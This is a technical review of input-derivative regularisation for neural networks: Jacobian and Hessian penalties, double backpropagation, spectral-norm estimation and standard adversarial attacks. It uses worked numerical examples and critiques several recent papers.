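# Penalising the Input Derivatives of Deep Networks, and Whether Mixup Does So Implicitly

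## Input derivatives, regularisation and Mixup: the background

Input-derivative regularisation trains a neural network so that small changes in its input produce only small changes in its output. The usual method adds a term to the training loss that penalises the network's first derivatives with respect to its input; some variants penalise second or higher derivatives. Researchers use it to improve accuracy on unseen data and to make the network harder to fool with small, deliberately chosen changes to an input. Mixup, introduced by Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017) in *mixup*, trains a network on weighted averages of pairs of examples and of their labels. It does not compute input derivatives, but Zou, Verma and colleagues (2022) argue in *MixupE* that Mixup implicitly penalises derivatives of every order.

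### Classifiers, losses and overfitting

Most of the networks in this literature are image classifiers. Such a network is a function f that takes an input x, a vector of d numbers such as pixel intensities, and returns C numbers, one per class. These raw scores z = f(x) are the logits, and the network's prediction is the class with the largest logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

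pⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / Σₘ exp(zₘ)

The label y is a "one-hot" vector, with a 1 at the correct class and 0 elsewhere. Training compares p with y using the cross-entropy loss, ℓ = −Σⱼ yⱼ log pⱼ. For a one-hot label, this is minus the logarithm of the probability on the correct class. The formula also works for the fractional labels that Mixup uses.

The ideal training objective is the expected risk, the average loss over every input the network f might meet. Nobody knows the distribution of those inputs, so standard practice is to minimise the average loss over the n training examples instead, which is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM). Zhang and colleagues point out a weakness of ERM, which is that the training loss depends on f at only n points. A large network can reach a very low training loss by memorising those points and still behave badly between them.

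Overfitting means fitting the training data more closely than the distribution they came from. The generalisation gap measures this as the expected loss on new data minus the loss on the training data. As the textbook chapter Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization* explains, one can only estimate the expected loss, by running the finished network on a test set kept out of training. A small gap does not by itself show that a network is good, since a network too simple to fit anything has a small gap and a high error.

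A regulariser is any addition to training that counters overfitting, most often an extra loss term with a coefficient that sets its strength. A familiar example is the L² penalty, or weight decay, which penalises the sum of the squared weights. For a linear model f(x) = Wx, this is the same as penalising the squared input derivatives, because those derivatives are the entries of W. In a deep network the two penalties differ, as Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019) note in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, and penalising the weights no longer directly controls how fast the output changes with the input.

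### Derivatives with respect to the input

The input-output Jacobian J(x) is the C × d matrix of first derivatives of the logits with respect to the inputs, with ∂fⱼ/∂xᵢ in row j and column i. The Frobenius norm measures the size of this matrix as the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The spectral norm measures it as the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector.

A function of two inputs with two logits makes these concrete:

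f₁(x) = x₁²x₂ + 0.1, f₂(x) = x₁x₂²

At the point x = (1, 1) the logits are 1.1 and 1, so the prediction is class 1, with probability 0.525. The rows of the Jacobian are (2x₁x₂, x₁²) and (x₂², 2x₁x₂), which here equal (2, 1) and (1, 2). The Frobenius norm is √(4 + 1 + 1 + 4) = √10, about 3.16. The spectral norm is 3, because the matrix sends (1, 1) to (3, 3) and stretches no other direction more. It leaves the length of (1, −1) unchanged. The squared Frobenius norm is the sum of the squares of both stretching factors, 3² + 1² = 10, so it reflects all directions together, while the spectral norm reflects only the direction stretched most.

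The input Hessian collects the second derivatives of a single output, so it describes how the first derivatives change. For f₁ its rows are (2x₂, 2x₁) and (2x₁, 0), which become (2, 2) and (2, 0) at the point (1, 1). Each logit has its own Hessian, and so does the loss.

Often only one direction matters. Take a vector v, move along the straight line x + av, and differentiate f(x + av) k times with respect to the number a, at a = 0. The result is the directional derivative of order k. At order 1 it equals J(x)v, and at order 2, for a single output with Hessian H, it equals vᵀHv. In the example, with v = (1, 1),

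f₁(x + av) = (1 + a)³ + 0.1 = 1.1 + 3a + 3a² + a³

so the directional derivatives of orders 1, 2 and 3 are 3, 6 and 6, and all later ones are zero. Along v = (1, 0) they are 2, 2 and 0. The length of v counts as well as its direction: doubling v multiplies the order-k derivative by 2ᵏ.

Taylor's theorem assembles these derivatives into an approximation of the function along the line. Writing Dᵏ for the directional derivative of order k,

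f(x + av) = f(x) + a D¹ + (a²/2) D² + … + (aᵏ/k!) Dᵏ + remainder

The theorem guarantees that the remainder shrinks faster than aᵏ as a goes to zero, but it doesn't bound the remainder at any particular a, so the expansion describes f only near x. In the example, the first-order approximation gives 1.4 at a = 0.1, where the true value is 1.431, and 4.1 at a = 1, where the true value is 8.1. Adding the remaining terms makes the approximation exact because the expansion of a cubic polynomial ends at the third-order term, but more terms are not guaranteed to fix the approximation for a network.

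### Three quantities called "the gradient"

Papers on neural networks use "gradient" for three different things, and logistic regression is enough to show the difference. It has a single logit z = wᵀx + b and predicts the positive class with probability p = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). Suppose w = (2, −1), b = 0, x = (1, 3) and the true label is 1. Then z = −1 and p is about 0.27.

The derivative of the loss with respect to the weights w is (p − y)x (Ye, 2026, *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning*), which here is about (−0.73, −2.19). Gradient descent uses it to update the network, and most textbooks mean this derivative when they say "the derivative". Grosse's *Taylor Approximations*, for instance, defines the Jacobian and the Hessian with respect to the weights throughout. The derivative of the logit with respect to the input is w itself, (2, −1), whatever the label. The derivative of the loss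 with respect to the input is (p − y)w, about (−1.46, 0.73). Input-derivative penalties act on the derivatives of the logits or of the loss with respect to the input, not on the weight gradient.

For a classifier with many classes the chain rule links the loss-input gradient to the Jacobian:

∇ₓℓ = J(x)ᵀ(p − y)

In the two-input example, with class 1 as the true label, this gives (−0.475, 0.475). Because of the factor p − y, the loss-input gradient can be small even when the Jacobian is large. Multiplying both logits in the example by 100 leaves every predicted class unchanged and makes the Jacobian a hundred times larger, but it also raises the probability of class 1 to 0.99995 and shrinks the loss-input gradient to about a hundredth of its former size. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found this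 problem in a published classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Almost every entry of the classifier's loss-input gradient was zero to machine precision, and dividing the logits by a constant restored the gradient.

### Two facts about ReLU networks

Many deep classifiers use the rectified linear unit, ReLU(t) = max(0, t), which replaces negative numbers with zero. A plain ReLU network alternates this operation with multiplication by weight matrices and the addition of constants called biases. As long as no unit switches between zero and positive output, the whole network is a linear function plus a constant. The input space therefore divides into regions within which the Jacobian is constant, as *LipBaB* (2021) explains. The Jacobian does not exist on the borders between regions.

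The second derivatives of a ReLU network's logits are zero almost everywhere, because the borders between its linear regions have no volume. Its Taylor expansion therefore ends at first order. The expansion is exact until the line x + av crosses a border, and beyond that point no higher-order term corrects it. The function bends only at kinks, where its derivatives are undefined. To measure curvature, *Feature-Function Curvature Analysis* (2025) therefore replaces ReLU with Softplus, log(1 + exp(t)), a smooth function of nearly the same shape.

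The loss is a different matter. Softmax and cross-entropy are smooth and curved, so the loss has a non-zero input Hessian even where the logits are perfectly linear. Singla, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation*, derived it exactly. In the notation above it is

J(x)ᵀ (diag(p) − ppᵀ) J(x)

where diag(p) is the matrix with the probabilities on its diagonal. The formula contains only first derivatives of the network. For a ReLU network, then, "penalising the input curvature" can mean something for the loss while meaning nothing, almost everywhere, for the logits.

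The second fact concerns networks without bias terms. Scaling the input of such a network by a positive number c scales every unit by c, and so f(cx) = c f(x). Differentiating both sides with respect to c at c = 1 gives

f(x) = J(x)x

The one-output network f(x) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + 2 ReLU(x₁ − x₂) has both units active at x = (3, 1). Its output is 4 + 4 = 8, its Jacobian J(x) is (3, −1), and J(x)x is also 8. Adding a bias of 1 inside the first unit raises the output to 9 but leaves the Jacobian unchanged, so J(x)x is still 8. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, prove that the difference between f(x) and J(x)x is always the sum of the biases, each multiplied by the derivative of the output with respect to it. They count as biases the running averages in batch normalisation, a standard layer that rescales a network's internal signals,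 and observe that in practical networks these are often much larger than the explicit bias parameters. The identity f(x) = J(x)x is exact for an idealised network without biases, but it may be a poor approximation for most image classifiers in use.

### Adversarial perturbations

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make the network err. Its size is most commonly measured by the max norm, so that a limit of ε means no pixel may change by more than ε. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that such perturbations exist because networks behave too linearly. If a linear score has n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, moving every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign increases the score by εmn. With thousands of pixels, changes too small to see add up to a large change in the score.

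The same reasoning gives their fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an attack that takes a single step:

x + ε sign(∇ₓℓ)

In the two-input example, the gradient of the loss with respect to the input at (1, 1) has signs (−, +), so FGSM with ε = 0.1 moves the input to (0.9, 1.1). The logits become 0.991 and 1.089, so the prediction changes from class 1 to class 2.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats such steps at a smaller size, and after each one moves the input back to the nearest point within the permitted distance of the original. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, proposed PGD as the strongest attack that uses only first derivatives. They also trained networks on the perturbed inputs it finds, a defence known as adversarial training. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network still classifies correctly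 under a given attack of a given size.

Both attacks follow the loss-input gradient, so a network whose gradient has vanished can look robust when it isn't. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, to address this. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one of them using a loss that is unaffected by rescaling the logits. The others are FAB and the Square Attack, which queries the network without using its gradients. They ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers on defences. It found a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported in all but two cases, and the drop exceeded ten percentage points for 13 models. Robustness figures based only on FGSM or a short run of PGD are therefore less reliable.

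### Mixup

Mixup draws two training examples at random, (x, y) and (x′, y′), and a weight λ between 0 and 1. It then trains on the blend

x̃ = λx + (1 − λ)x′, ỹ = λy + (1 − λ)y′

Suppose x = (1, 3) belongs to class 1, with label (1, 0), and x′ = (5, 1) belongs to class 2, with label (0, 1). Mixup with λ = 0.75 gives the blended input (2, 2.5) and the label (0.75, 0.25). The training loss at that point is lowest when the network gives class 1 a probability of 0.75.

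The weight λ comes from a Beta(α, α) distribution, which is symmetric about one half. At α = 1, every value of λ is equally likely. Smaller values of α push λ towards 0 or 1, so that most blends lie close to one of the originals, and as α goes to zero, Mixup turns into ERM. Zhang and colleagues used α = 1 on CIFAR-10 and found that α between 0.1 and 0.4 worked best on ImageNet, a set of 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Their implementation blends each batch with a shuffled copy of itself, which adds almost no computation to training. Blending three or more examples gave no further gain, and blending only pairs from the same class removed the benefit.

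If the mixing distance is a = 1 − λ, the blended input is x + a(x′ − x), a point on the line from x to x′. With v = x′ − x, a Taylor expansion of f(x + av) brings derivatives into the analysis of Mixup. However, the steps are not small, because when λ is uniform, half of all blends are separated from the nearer original by more than a quarter of the distance between x and x′.

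## Penalising the first derivative: what is measured and how it is computed

Drucker and Le Cun (1991), in *Improving generalization performance in character recognition*, trained a network so that small changes in the input would change the output as little as possible. They called their method double backpropagation and returned to it a year later in *Improving generalization performance using double backpropagation* (1992). It adds to the ordinary training loss a second term that depends on the Jacobian. In the version that Etmann (2019), in *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation*, calls classical, this term is the squared length of the loss-input gradient, so the quantity to minimise for one example is

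ℓ(f(x), y) + μ ‖∇ₓℓ(f(x), y)‖²

where μ sets the strength of the penalty.

### Two backward passes

Backpropagation applies the chain rule one operation at a time, starting from the network's output and working backwards. In ordinary training, a single backward pass computes the derivative of the loss with respect to every weight. Double backpropagation first runs a backward pass down to the input to compute ∇ₓℓ, then squares its entries and sums them. This sum depends on the weights, and gradient descent requires its derivative with respect to them. A second backward pass computes that derivative by differentiating through both the forward pass and the first backward pass.

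A network with one input and one hidden unit shows why both are necessary. Let t = w₁x, h = t² and z = w₂h, with x = 1, w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 3, and suppose the penalty is the squared derivative of z with respect to x. The forward pass gives t = 1, h = 1 and z = 3. The first backward pass gives dz/dh = 3, then dz/dt = 2t × 3 = 6, then dz/dx = 6w₁ = 6, so the penalty is 36. The weight w₁ affects dz/dx in two ways. It is a factor in the last multiplication, which contributes 6 to the derivative of dz/dx with respect to w₁. It also determines t, which the backward pass reuses in the factor 2t, and this contributes another 6. The total is 12, so the derivative of the penalty with respect to w₁ is 2 × 6 × 12 = 144, whereas a calculation that ignored the forward pass would give 72.

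With ReLU in place of the square, the slope of the hidden unit is 0 or 1 and does not vary with t, so the contribution through t disappears. Etmann shows that piecewise linear activations can reduce the computation for Jacobian penalties by up to a third. However, the Jacobian of a ReLU network jumps at the borders between its linear regions, so the penalty jumps too, and the penalty's derivative does not reflect the jump. Etmann argues that this causes little trouble in practice because training averages over batches of examples.

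Drucker and Le Cun derived their formulas only for networks with one hidden layer. Software now does the derivation for networks of any depth, as long as the backward step of each operation is itself made of operations the software can differentiate. *Chainer* (2019), an article on the deep-learning library of that name, describes memory use as the main difficulty. In a naive implementation, stored objects refer to each other in a circle, which keeps them in memory longer than necessary. The library breaks the circle by creating a new node for the stored output during the backward pass.

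### Logits, probabilities or loss

A backward pass has to start from a single number, so we can combine a network's C logits z into a weighted sum u·z, where u is a vector of C weights. Differentiating this sum with respect to the input gives uᵀJ, a weighted sum of the rows of the Jacobian J. Most first-derivative penalties differ only in their choice of u and in what they do with uᵀJ. Setting u = p − y gives the loss-input gradient. Setting u to a vector with 1 in position j and 0 elsewhere gives row j, and summing the squared lengths of all the rows gives the squared Frobenius norm.

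Sokolić, Giryes and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Large Margin Deep Neural Networks*, penalise the Jacobian of the probabilities p. By the chain rule, this is (diag(p) − ppᵀ)J, where J is the Jacobian of the logits. Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018), in *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization*, penalise J itself, citing earlier work where this generalised better. They compare it with the cross-Lipschitz penalty, which squares the differences between the rows of J for every pair of classes.

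The two-input example from the background section, with logits x₁²x₂ + 0.1 and x₁x₂² at the point (1, 1), shows how much these quantities can differ. The last column gives their values when both logits are again multiplied by 100.

| Penalty | Vector or matrix whose entries it squares and sums | Value at (1, 1) | Value with logits × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit Jacobian | J | 10 | 100,000 |
| Cross-Lipschitz | row 1 − row 2 | 2 | 20,000 |
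| Probability Jacobian | (diag(p) − ppᵀ)J | 0.25 | 0.00008 |
| Loss-input gradient | Jᵀ(p − y), true class 1 | 0.45 | 0.00004 |

Training can therefore reduce a penalty on the probabilities or the loss by making the network more confident, without making its logits less sensitive to the input. It can reduce a penalty on the logits in the opposite way, by shrinking all the logits together, which leaves the boundary between the classes unchanged. The cross-entropy loss discourages this shrinking because it falls as the correct logit rises relative to the others.

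The cross-Lipschitz value is much smaller than the logit value because the Jacobian stretches inputs most, by a factor of 3, along the direction (1, 1). A step in that direction raises both logits equally and leaves the probabilities unchanged. Only the difference between the rows matters for a change of class. Jakubovitz and Giryes estimate the distance to the decision boundary to first order by dividing the gap between two logits by the length of the difference between their rows. Here the estimate is 0.1/√2, or about 0.071, and solving for the boundary along the row difference gives the same value. To justify their own penalty, they replace the denominator with √2 times the Frobenius norm of J. This gives a lower bound on the first-order distance, but in the example the bound is only 0.022.

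They nevertheless prefer the logit Jacobian, partly because the cross-Lipschitz penalty requires C(C − 1)/2 terms, while theirs requires C gradients. But both penalties can be computed from the same C gradients, because the sum of ‖gⱼ − gₖ‖² over all pairs equals C Σ‖gⱼ‖² − ‖Σgⱼ‖², where gⱼ is row j of the Jacobian. In the example this is 2 × 10 − 18 = 2, which agrees with the table.

Two details of their procedure affect comparisons with other work. They apply the penalty in a second phase, after ordinary training, so it can be used on existing networks. They also penalise the square root of the summed squares rather than the sum itself. As the sum shrinks, the derivative of its square root grows relative to its own, so the same coefficient has a stronger effect than it would on the sum when the network's Jacobian is already small.

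### The exact Frobenius norm and its random estimate

Computing the exact squared Frobenius norm requires all C rows of the Jacobian, one per class, and each backward pass computes one row. The final pass to the weights must then go back through all C of these computations, so the extra computation grows in proportion to the number of classes. That may be tolerable for the ten classes of CIFAR-10, but ImageNet has 1,000. Differentiating forwards from the input is worse because it computes one column per pass, and the Jacobian for CIFAR-10 has 3,072 columns, one per input value. Jakubovitz and Giryes describe their overhead as one additional backpropagation step, but they also count one gradient per class. Software can process those gradients in parallel, but the total arithmetic still grows with C.

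Hoffman and colleagues avoid the growth by taking u at random. Let u be a vector of length 1 whose direction is uniformly distributed in the C-dimensional space of logits. Then

‖uᵀJ‖² = uᵀJJᵀu = Σⱼ Σₖ uⱼuₖ (JJᵀ)ⱼₖ

Flipping the sign of one coordinate of u leaves its distribution unchanged, so the average of uⱼuₖ is zero whenever j and k differ. The squares of the C coordinates add up to 1 and all have the same average, which must be 1/C. Only the diagonal of JJᵀ survives the averaging, and the diagonal sums to the squared Frobenius norm. Hence

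‖J‖²_F = C × E‖uᵀJ‖²

The algorithm for one batch of training examples is short:

1. For each example, draw C independent standard normal numbers and divide them by the length of the vector they form. This gives u.
2. Add up u·z over the batch and run one backward pass to the inputs. This gives uᵀJ for every example.
3. Square the lengths, multiply by C, and average over the batch. With several random vectors per example, average over those too.
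4. Multiply by half the penalty coefficient, add the result to the training loss, and run the backward pass to the weights.

Step 2 needs one pass for the whole batch because each example's logits depend only on its own input. Batch normalisation breaks this condition during training because it rescales each example using statistics that depend on the others.

The Jacobian J = diag(3, 4) has squared Frobenius norm 9 + 16 = 25 and spectral norm 4. A random unit vector u = (cos θ, sin θ) gives the estimate 2(9 cos²θ + 16 sin²θ) = 25 − 7 cos 2θ for the squared Frobenius norm. Single draws lie between 18 and 32 and average 25, with a standard deviation of about 5. Choosing one row at random and doubling its squared length also gives an average of 25, but every draw is either 18 or 32, so the standard deviation is 7.

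The paper's equation 7 and printed algorithm include the factor C, but equation 8, which gives the average over a finite number of draws, omits it. In the example, equation 8 as printed would average 12.5. Someone who implemented it for ImageNet would apply a penalty 1,000 times weaker than intended at the same coefficient. Johansson, Engsner and colleagues (2022) include the factor in their version of the formula in *Exact Spectral Norm Regularization for Neural Networks*.

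The error of the estimate falls with the square root of the number of draws, and Hoffman and colleagues expect averaging over a batch to reduce it in the same way. If 100 examples all had the Jacobian diag(3, 4), the 20% scatter of a single draw would shrink to 2% for the batch. They tested this on MNIST, which contains handwritten digits in ten classes, with a small convolutional network and batches of 100. One draw per example gave nearly the same test accuracy and the same Jacobian norm as the exact calculation. Training took about 1.3 times as long as without the penalty. The largest slowdown they observed was a factor of about 2, for a larger network, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10.

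On the MNIST test set, the Jacobian penalty reduced the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian from 32.9 without regularisation to 1.1, compared with 21.5 for dropout (which switches off random units during training) and 4.6 for weight decay. Weight decay achieved much of the reduction without computing any input derivative. These figures are comparable only within one study, because the norm depends on the scale of the inputs. For example, doubling every pixel value and halving the first layer's weights changes no prediction but halves the Jacobian.

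### Penalising the spectral norm

The theory behind these penalties often concerns the spectral norm instead. Sokolić and colleagues prove that the distance from a training example to the decision boundary is at least its score divided by the largest spectral norm of the Jacobian nearby, where the score is √2 times the gap between the two highest outputs. Their bound on the generalisation gap tightens as that distance grows. The derivative of the spectral norm, however, requires a singular value decomposition of J, a costly factorisation that isolates its stretching factors. They therefore penalise the Frobenius norm as a substitute, which they justify with the inequality

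‖J‖²_F / rank(J) ≤ ‖J‖₂² ≤ ‖J‖²_F

For diag(3, 4), the inequality is 12.5 ≤ 16 ≤ 25. With C classes the rank can be as high as C, so on ImageNet the two squared norms could differ by a factor of up to 1,000. For diag(3, 4), penalising the squared Frobenius norm shrinks both stretching factors, because its derivative with respect to the two diagonal entries is (6, 8). The derivative of the squared spectral norm is (0, 8), so penalising it shrinks only the larger factor until the two are equal.

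Penalising an upper bound on the spectral norm takes less computation. The Jacobian J of a ReLU network is a product of weight matrices, with the rows of inactive units set to zero, so the product of the matrices' spectral norms is never smaller than the spectral norm of J. One can therefore penalise the spectral norm of each weight matrix, which does not require any inputs. The bound can be very loose. For example, two linear layers with weights diag(10, 0.1) and diag(0.1, 10) together compute the identity, which has spectral norm 1, but the product of their spectral norms is 100.

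Johansson and colleagues estimate the spectral norm of J itself by power iteration. Starting from a random input vector v, they compute u = Jv and then Jᵀu, and each round turns v further towards the direction that J stretches most. The ratio ‖Jᵀu‖/‖u‖ estimates the spectral norm from below. For J = diag(3, 4), whose spectral norm is 4, starting from the direction (1, 1) gives estimates of 3.67, 3.87 and 3.95 after one, two and three rounds. The method never builds J. It computes Jᵀu with an ordinary backward pass, and Jv by sending v forward through the network with all biases set to zero and each ReLU unit kept on or off as it was for the real input. The paper gives the estimate as ‖u‖/‖v‖, which is correct only if v stands for the vector before its last update.

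Batch normalisation needs special treatment here too, so the method freezes its mean and variance at the current batch's values while computing the penalty. One round of iteration proved accurate enough. On a small convolutional network, the method was slower than the bound on the weight matrices at large batch sizes, but still about 100 times faster than computing the spectral norm directly.

Etmann mentions the squared length of Jv, for a single random unit vector v, as a stand-in for the spectral norm, since it corresponds to one step of power iteration. This value never exceeds the squared spectral norm, but its average over draws is the squared Frobenius norm divided by the number of inputs, by the same argument as for Hoffman and colleagues' estimator. Training with a fresh draw at each step therefore penalises the Frobenius norm rather than the spectral norm.

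The choice between the two norms seems to matter little in practice. In Johansson and colleagues' comparison, test accuracy under the two penalties differed by at most 0.22 percentage points on each of three image datasets, and neither penalty produced models that were consistently harder to attack.

### Working layer by layer

Sokolić and colleagues also proposed a simplified penalty for large networks. For each example, it picks one output at random and penalises that output's gradient with respect to the input of a given layer, treating the layer's input as fixed. This requires computing one additional gradient per example. The penalty still uses derivatives of the final output, while two papers from 2026 penalise the derivatives of the layers in between.

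Martnishn (2026), in *DREG*, penalises the Jacobian of each layer separately. A layer that multiplies its input by W, adds a bias and applies an activation φ has the Jacobian diag(φ′(z))W, where z here stands for the values just before the activation. The penalty is the squared Frobenius norm of that matrix, averaged over the L layers:

(1/L) Σ over layers Σᵢ φ′(zᵢ)² ‖Wᵢ‖²

where Wᵢ is row i of the layer's weight matrix. Everything in the formula is available after the forward pass, so the ordinary backward pass to the weights is enough and double backpropagation is unnecessary. For ReLU, φ′ is 0 or 1, and the penalty reduces to weight decay on the units that are active for the current input.

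The formula ignores the interaction between layers. The two layers diag(10, 0.1) and diag(0.1, 10) incur a penalty of about 100, although the network they form is the identity, with a squared Frobenius norm of 2. The layer penalties still bound the norm of the whole network's Jacobian, through the product of the layers' norms, but that bound can be far above the true value.

Martnishn ran 960 experiments on small fully connected networks, one for each combination of four activations, six regularisers, eight datasets and five random seeds. Average test accuracy was 76.70% with DREG, 76.55% with dropout, 76.43% with spectral normalisation (which rescales each weight matrix to limit its spectral norm) and 76.27% with no regulariser. DREG's advantage was statistically significant over no regulariser, weight decay and a loss-input gradient penalty, but not over dropout or spectral normalisation.

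Several of the paper's broader statements conflict with its own tables. It concludes that DREG and spectral normalisation are the only methods to beat the unregularised network on both clean and corrupted data, but spectral normalisation scored 77.11% on clean data, below the unregularised network's 77.39%. The overall averages imply five clean datasets and three corrupted ones, while another table labels four of each. The paper also reports that DREG helps most when data are scarce, yet its smallest advantage was on the dataset with the third-fewest training examples. It cites Sokolić and colleagues as precedent on "smooth function approximation", but their experiments are on image classification. The result that still holds is a gain of less than half a percentage point over no regularisation, on small networks.

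The companion paper, Martnishn and Anderson (2026), in *Layer-Wise Derivative Controlled Networks*, tracks derivatives during the forward pass. Alongside each layer's output it carries a matrix S, the Jacobian of that output with respect to the network's input, and updates it by the rule

S_new = diag(φ′(z)) W S_old

The paper uses one name for three different penalties. The main text defines the penalty as the sum of ‖S‖²_F over the layers, a later proposition bounds each layer's own Jacobian, as in *DREG*, and the appendix penalises only the Jacobian of the final output. The method replaces the second backward pass with ordinary backpropagation through S. However, S has one column for each of the d input dimensions, so updating it takes about d times as much computation as a forward pass, or 784 times for an MNIST image. The paper gives this figure in one place but elsewhere says the update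 takes the same amount of computation as a forward pass.

The clearest evidence for the penalty comes from regression on five families of synthetic functions, where adding it lowered the 90th percentile of the gradient norm by 32% to 88% and changed test error by about 4% at most. On MNIST, with four network sizes and three seeds, the penalty lowered the 99th percentile of the input-gradient norm in all 24 paired comparisons. In the smallest ReLU network, that percentile fell from 3.01 to 1.69, and accuracy fell from 96.33% to 96.05%.

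The comparison with double backpropagation is uninformative because the loss-input gradient penalty used as a baseline had almost no effect on the input gradient. In the same ReLU network, the mean norm was 0.169 without it and 0.170 with it, which suggests that its coefficient was too small. The paper's headline figure, a 23.1% reduction in "peak gradient volatility", is also easy to misread. It is the reduction in the ratio of the 99th percentile to the mean for networks with both learned polynomial activations and the paper's penalty, relative to the average of all other configurations. Plain ReLU networks with the same penalty had a slightly lower ratio, and in one size of polynomial network the largest gradient rose from 12.5 to 19.7 with the penalty.

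Martnishn and Anderson's remaining experiments do not isolate the penalty's effect. On CIFAR-10 images with added noise, blur and similar corruptions, their network averaged 63.8% accuracy against 61.5% for a standard one, and under a ten-step PGD attack it did about one percentage point better, but the two networks differ in their activations as well as in the penalty. On Yelp restaurant reviews, the polynomial network scored 70.2% and a ReLU network 59.0%, but both used the penalty, so the comparison does not measure its effect. The appendix describes the Yelp model as a single layer from 300 inputs to one output, which cannot have the 3.2 million parameters reported in the main text.

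### Uses beyond classifiers

Any training loss that contains an input derivative requires the same computation. Etmann lists contractive autoencoders, which penalise the Jacobian of a network that compresses its input into a short code, so that similar inputs receive similar codes. Some generative adversarial networks, in which one network learns to produce images and another learns to tell them from real ones, use gradient penalties to make training converge.

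A recent application is in robotics. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RobustVLA*, fine-tune vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements, by reinforcement learning. They penalise

min(‖∇ₛ log π(a|s)‖², G)

where s is the observation, π(a|s) is the probability the model assigns to the action a it took, and G is a fixed ceiling. Since −log π(a|s) is the cross-entropy loss with the chosen action as the label, this is a capped version of Drucker and Le Cun's penalty, and it needs only one gradient per example, however many actions are available. The cap has a side effect. Above G the penalty is constant and its derivative is zero, so it stops acting on exactly those observations to which the model is most sensitive.

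In simulated manipulation tasks with five kinds of image disturbance, including shifts, rotations and occlusions, the model fine-tuned with RobustVLA had a success rate of 82.5%, compared with 80.8% for a reinforcement-learning method without the derivative penalty. RobustVLA also penalises abrupt changes in the model's average action from one update to the next and collects its training data under added noise, so the 1.7-point difference can't be attributed to the derivative penalty alone. In a separate test on one group of tasks, with rotated images and noisy actions, removing either penalty lowered the success rate.

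## Penalising second and higher derivatives

A Jacobian penalty acts only at the training inputs, so it can be small even when the output changes sharply between them. Suppose a one-input network computes f(x) = sin²(πx), and the training inputs are x = 0, 1 and 2. The slope, and therefore the penalty, is zero at all three, but the output climbs to 1 halfway between neighbouring inputs. Rifai, Glorot and colleagues (2011), in *Adding noise to the input of a model trained with a regularized objective*, make the same point with an infinitely thin spike, whose slope is zero at the tip but infinite right beside it. In the sin² example, the second derivative does reflect the climb, since it is 2π², about 19.7, at every training input.

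A curvature penalty therefore adds a term for the input Hessian, but the function can still vary between training inputs without being penalised. For example, sin⁴(πx) has zero slope and curvature at the three training inputs, and it also rises to 1 between them.

### Curvature-driven smoothing

Bishop (1993), in *Curvature-Driven Smoothing*, derived a training algorithm for the penalty

½ Σ over examples Σₗ Σₙ (∂²yₙ/∂xₗ²)²

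where xₗ is input l and yₙ is output n. The method was meant for interpolation, where a network has to produce continuous values and the user knows in advance that the true function is smooth. The forward pass computes each unit's activation together with its first and second derivatives with respect to one input. For a sigmoid unit in a single hidden layer, with activation z and incoming weight w, the second derivative is z(1 − z)(1 − 2z)w². The backward pass then carries three quantities per unit instead of the usual one, each already summed over the outputs.

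Both passes must be repeated for each input, so the extra computation grows with the number of inputs but not with the number of outputs. Bishop therefore recommends the algorithm for networks with few inputs, whereas a network that takes CIFAR-10 images has 3,072.

The penalty also includes only the diagonal of the Hessian. It is zero for the function x₁x₂, although that function's second derivative along the direction (1, 1) is 2. The first logit of the two-input example, x₁²x₂ + 0.1, has a Hessian with rows (2, 2) and (2, 0) at the point (1, 1). The squares of its entries sum to 12, but Bishop's penalty includes only the diagonal entries, which contribute 4.

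### Estimating the Hessian from gradients

For CIFAR-10, the full Hessian of one output has about 9.4 million entries. A Hessian-vector product avoids computing them. Differentiating the single number ∇f·v with respect to the input, for a fixed vector v, gives Hv. This takes one more backward pass, however many inputs there are. In the example, ∇f is (2x₁x₂, x₁²), so with v = (1, 1) the number is 2x₁x₂ + x₁². Its derivatives at x = (1, 1) are (4, 2), which is Hv. If the entries of v are independent standard normal numbers, the average of ‖Hv‖² is the squared Frobenius norm of H, by the argument behind Hoffman and colleagues' estimator for the Jacobian.

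Training on this penalty requires a third differentiation, with respect to the weights. Rifai et al. (2011), in *Higher Order Contractive Auto-Encoder*, save one of the three by comparing gradients at two nearby points:

‖H‖²_F ≈ E‖∇f(x) − ∇f(x + ε)‖² / σ²

Here ε is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each input. To first order, the two gradients differ by Hε, and the averaging works as before. In the example, the right-hand side equals 12 + 7σ², which is 12.07 at σ = 0.1 and 19 at σ = 1. The 7σ² term comes from the third derivative. The paper applies both this penalty and a Jacobian penalty to an encoder, and reports that the resulting codes were a better starting point for training deep networks than those from earlier methods.

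The report by Rifai, Glorot and colleagues takes a cheaper route that needs only one gradient. It evaluates the Jacobian penalty at the noisy input x + ε instead of at x. For a single output, expanding the average over the noise gives

E‖J(x + ε)‖² ≈ ‖J(x)‖² + σ²‖H(x)‖²_F + σ² × (a product of first and third derivatives)

The report gives the Hessian term a coefficient of 2σ² because it drops a factor of ½ from its own expansion. In the example, the average is 5 + 14σ² + 7σ⁴. The Hessian contributes 12 of the 14 in the σ² coefficient, and the product of first and third derivatives contributes the other 2. That product can be negative for other functions, so the method is not purely a curvature penalty.

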